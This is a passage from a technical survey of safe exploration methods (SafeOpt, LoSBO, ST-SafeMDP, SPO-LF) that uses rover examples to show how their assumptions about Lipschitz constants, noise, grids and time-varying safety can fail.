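Bottero and colleagues point out that if a method already has a valid kernel and norm bound, the GP's intervals are enough to keep the agent safe, so L only adds a risk of error. They also compared StageOpt with ISE, which needs no L, and showed how much a single L can slow exploration when the slope of g varies.

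Two criticisms of SafeOpt are fair. Bottero and colleagues object to requiring the Lipschitz constant L in addition to the norm bound, and remove L, whereas Fiedler and colleagues replace the norm bound with L.

Tokmak and colleagues add that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm. This is true when data are the only source, since safe readings give only a lower bound on either. But L can also come from physics or design limits, and nobody has shown a comparable source for the norm. L is therefore the easier assumption to defend when a single violation would be a disaster. The case for ISE is stronger when the slope of g varies greatly across the domain and the user has plenty of data from similar systems to choose the kernel. Even so, ISE's experiments used a constant b = 2, so they did not show that anyone could supply the norm bound its joint guarantee needs.

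### The noise model

The assumed noise level is the easiest assumption to test safely, because the agent can measure repeatedly at a seed state. Assuming too little noise is unsafe, while assuming too much slows exploration. Repeated measurements at one state do not show whether the noise is larger at other states, and they may miss rare faults. After 100 measurements without an error above a given size, such errors could still occur in up to about 3% of measurements.

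Rare faults are especially dangerous for LoSBO because it can certify ground as safe from a single reading. Suppose the rover stands on a slope of 24° and a faulty sensor reads 5°. With L = 2 and E = 1°, LoSBO certifies all ground within 9.5 m, although the slope may exceed the 25° limit after half a metre. A GP would combine the faulty reading with neighbouring readings, which usually reduces the fault's effect. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so LoSBO's safety guarantee is no longer certain under it.

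Noise can also cause false alarms. If the error can reach 1°, a safe square of 24.5° may read 25.5°, and the operator may order an unnecessary emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues suggest setting E to twice the true noise limit. The rover then enters only new squares that are safe by at least 1°, so even the worst reading there stays within the safety limit.

Other researchers have relaxed the noise assumption but kept the norm bound. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) requires only that the user can sample from the noise, but still assumes that the user knows the norm.

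### Cutting the domain into a grid

SafeOpt needs a finite list of candidates, so its users divide continuous ranges into a grid. When the candidates are controller settings, a coarse grid makes the next candidate harder to certify but does not make the tests unsafe, because the agent tests exactly the settings on the list. With 10,000 candidates spread over two parameters that each range from 0 to 1, neighbours are 0.01 apart, and L = 2 requires a safety margin of 0.02 to certify the next one. With eight parameters, the same number of candidates leaves gaps of about 0.3 and requires a margin of about 0.6. The typical sign of this problem is that no expanders remain although the measured values are far above h.

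Tokmak and colleagues found that SafeOpt hardly explored when tuning six or eight settings on simulated robots, even with a small norm bound. Their method made progress by placing a separate fine grid around each combination it tested.

LoS-GP-UCB is a variant of LoSBO that needs no grid. It uses each reading to certify a ball around the tested setting as safe, then searches these balls with an ordinary optimiser for the highest upper bound. It keeps LoSBO's safety guarantee but does not use expanders, so it may leave parts of the safe region unexplored.

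A coarse grid can also be unsafe for a rover, because a single slope value represents a whole square. If L = 2 and the rover measures the slope at the centre of a one-metre square, a corner may be up to 1.4° steeper. To keep the whole square within 25°, the slope at its centre must be at most 23.6°.

### Cliffs, rocks and other sudden hazards

The 2018 SafeExpOpt-MDP paper by Wachi and colleagues excludes, in a footnote, hazards that are either present or absent, such as rocks and cliffs. This is a serious limit for a method meant for Martian terrain.

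Suppose the rover is on ground with a 10° slope that ends at an 80° cliff one metre away. If an engineer expects gentle terrain and sets L = 2, the rover will certify everything within 7.5 m as safe, including the cliff. The rover could not detect the cliff from its readings, because the slope is 10° right up to the edge. On a grid of one-metre squares, L = 70 would be valid, but a reading of 10° would then certify only the ground within 0.2 m. That area contains no other square, so the rover would be safe but unable to move.

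A different measurement can sometimes restore smoothness. The distance to the nearest cliff changes by at most one metre for every metre the rover drives, so it always has L = 1. To use it, the rover needs a sensor that detects the cliff from a distance.

### Safety that changes over time

A certified state may also become unsafe later. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (Wachi, Kajino and Munawar, 2018) gives the example of a rover near the Moon's poles, where the light it needs for power and vision changes greatly over time. The paper's algorithm, ST-SafeMDP, uses a spatio-temporal GP whose kernel measures similarity in both place and time, so recent readings count for more than old ones.

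The algorithm also uses two Lipschitz constants, L_s for distance and L_t for time. Suppose the safety value is the available solar power above the rover's minimum, so h = 0. The value's lower bound at the rover's square is 3, with L_s = 1 per metre and L_t = 0.5 per time step. If the rover takes no further readings, it can certify squares up to 2.5 m away after one step and 2 m away after two. After seven steps, it can no longer certify even its own square.

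SafeMDP's requirement of a path back to the old safe region is not enough when safety changes over time, because that region may have become unsafe by the time the rover returns. Each state should instead lead to one that will be safe at the next step. But the rover does not yet know the next safe region, which itself depends on the one after it. ST-SafeMDP removes this dependency by using the Lipschitz constants to find states that will still be safe two steps after the latest reading. It then chooses targets that keep the number of certified states high, even under the worst possible future readings.

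This reduces the danger of getting trapped but does not remove it, since the safe region may later shrink to nothing. L_t is also another number that someone has to justify. If it is too low, the rover relies on old readings for too long, and readings taken at the same place over time will differ by more than noise and L_t can account for. The paper excludes hazards that appear suddenly between two steps, because no earlier reading would reveal them.

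### Predicting safety from what the agent senses

An agent that can see ahead does not need smoothness between neighbouring states. Wachi, Wei and Sui (2021), in *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations*, let the agent sense a list of features φ(s) for every state within range, such as distances from a laser scanner. It measures the safety value itself only at its current state. The algorithm, SPO-LF, assumes that

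g(s) = w(θᵀφ(s)),

where θ is a list of unknown weights and w is a known increasing function. States with the same features are then equally safe, however far apart they are, and neighbouring states can differ sharply. This resembles the analogies of Roderick and colleagues, except that here the agent learns the connection from its readings.

SPO-LF estimates θ, calculates an interval for the safety value of each state in view, and enters only states that it has certified as safe and can leave again. It moves towards high reward, but if the best next state is not certified, it first visits certified states with features that are poorly known. Without this rule, it often got stuck.

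The theorem guarantees that every visited state is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. It requires a safe starting set, noise that is rarely extreme and enough early data that vary in every feature. If w is linear, the theorem sets no minimum amount of variation. If w is logistic, with five features, a noise level of 0.1 and weights of total length 1, the agent needs at least about 55,000 readings, from earlier data or a large seed, before it relies on its predictions. The guarantee itself is also in some doubt, because the interval width comes from a result about a single estimate and does not grow with the number of steps or states.

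The first experiment used grids of 25 by 25 squares with random features, a linear w and ten initial samples. SPO-LF and the GP methods took no unsafe actions, while a version of SPO-LF that ignored safety took 3.4 on average. SPO-LF also approached the best possible reward. The GP method that assumed smoothness between neighbouring squares did not reach a near-optimal policy, because the random features made safety vary without any spatial pattern. The experiment therefore shows that SPO-LF can earn more reward in such a world, but not that it is safer than a GP.

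The second experiment used Safety-Gym, where an agent had to reach a goal among hazards that it could detect with a laser scanner. In 200 runs, SPO-LF took no unsafe actions, while three standard methods that limit expected cost all took some and earned about the same reward. SPO-LF used a logistic w and 40 initial samples. With the settings in the calculation above, 40 samples would be far too few for the theorem to apply.

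SPO-LF fails when the features omit something that affects safety. A laser scanner may not distinguish loose sand from firm sand, in which case a rover that has driven only on firm sand will certify both as safe. The error can be detected once the rover has entered the loose sand, because it has then measured very different safety values at two states with nearly identical features.
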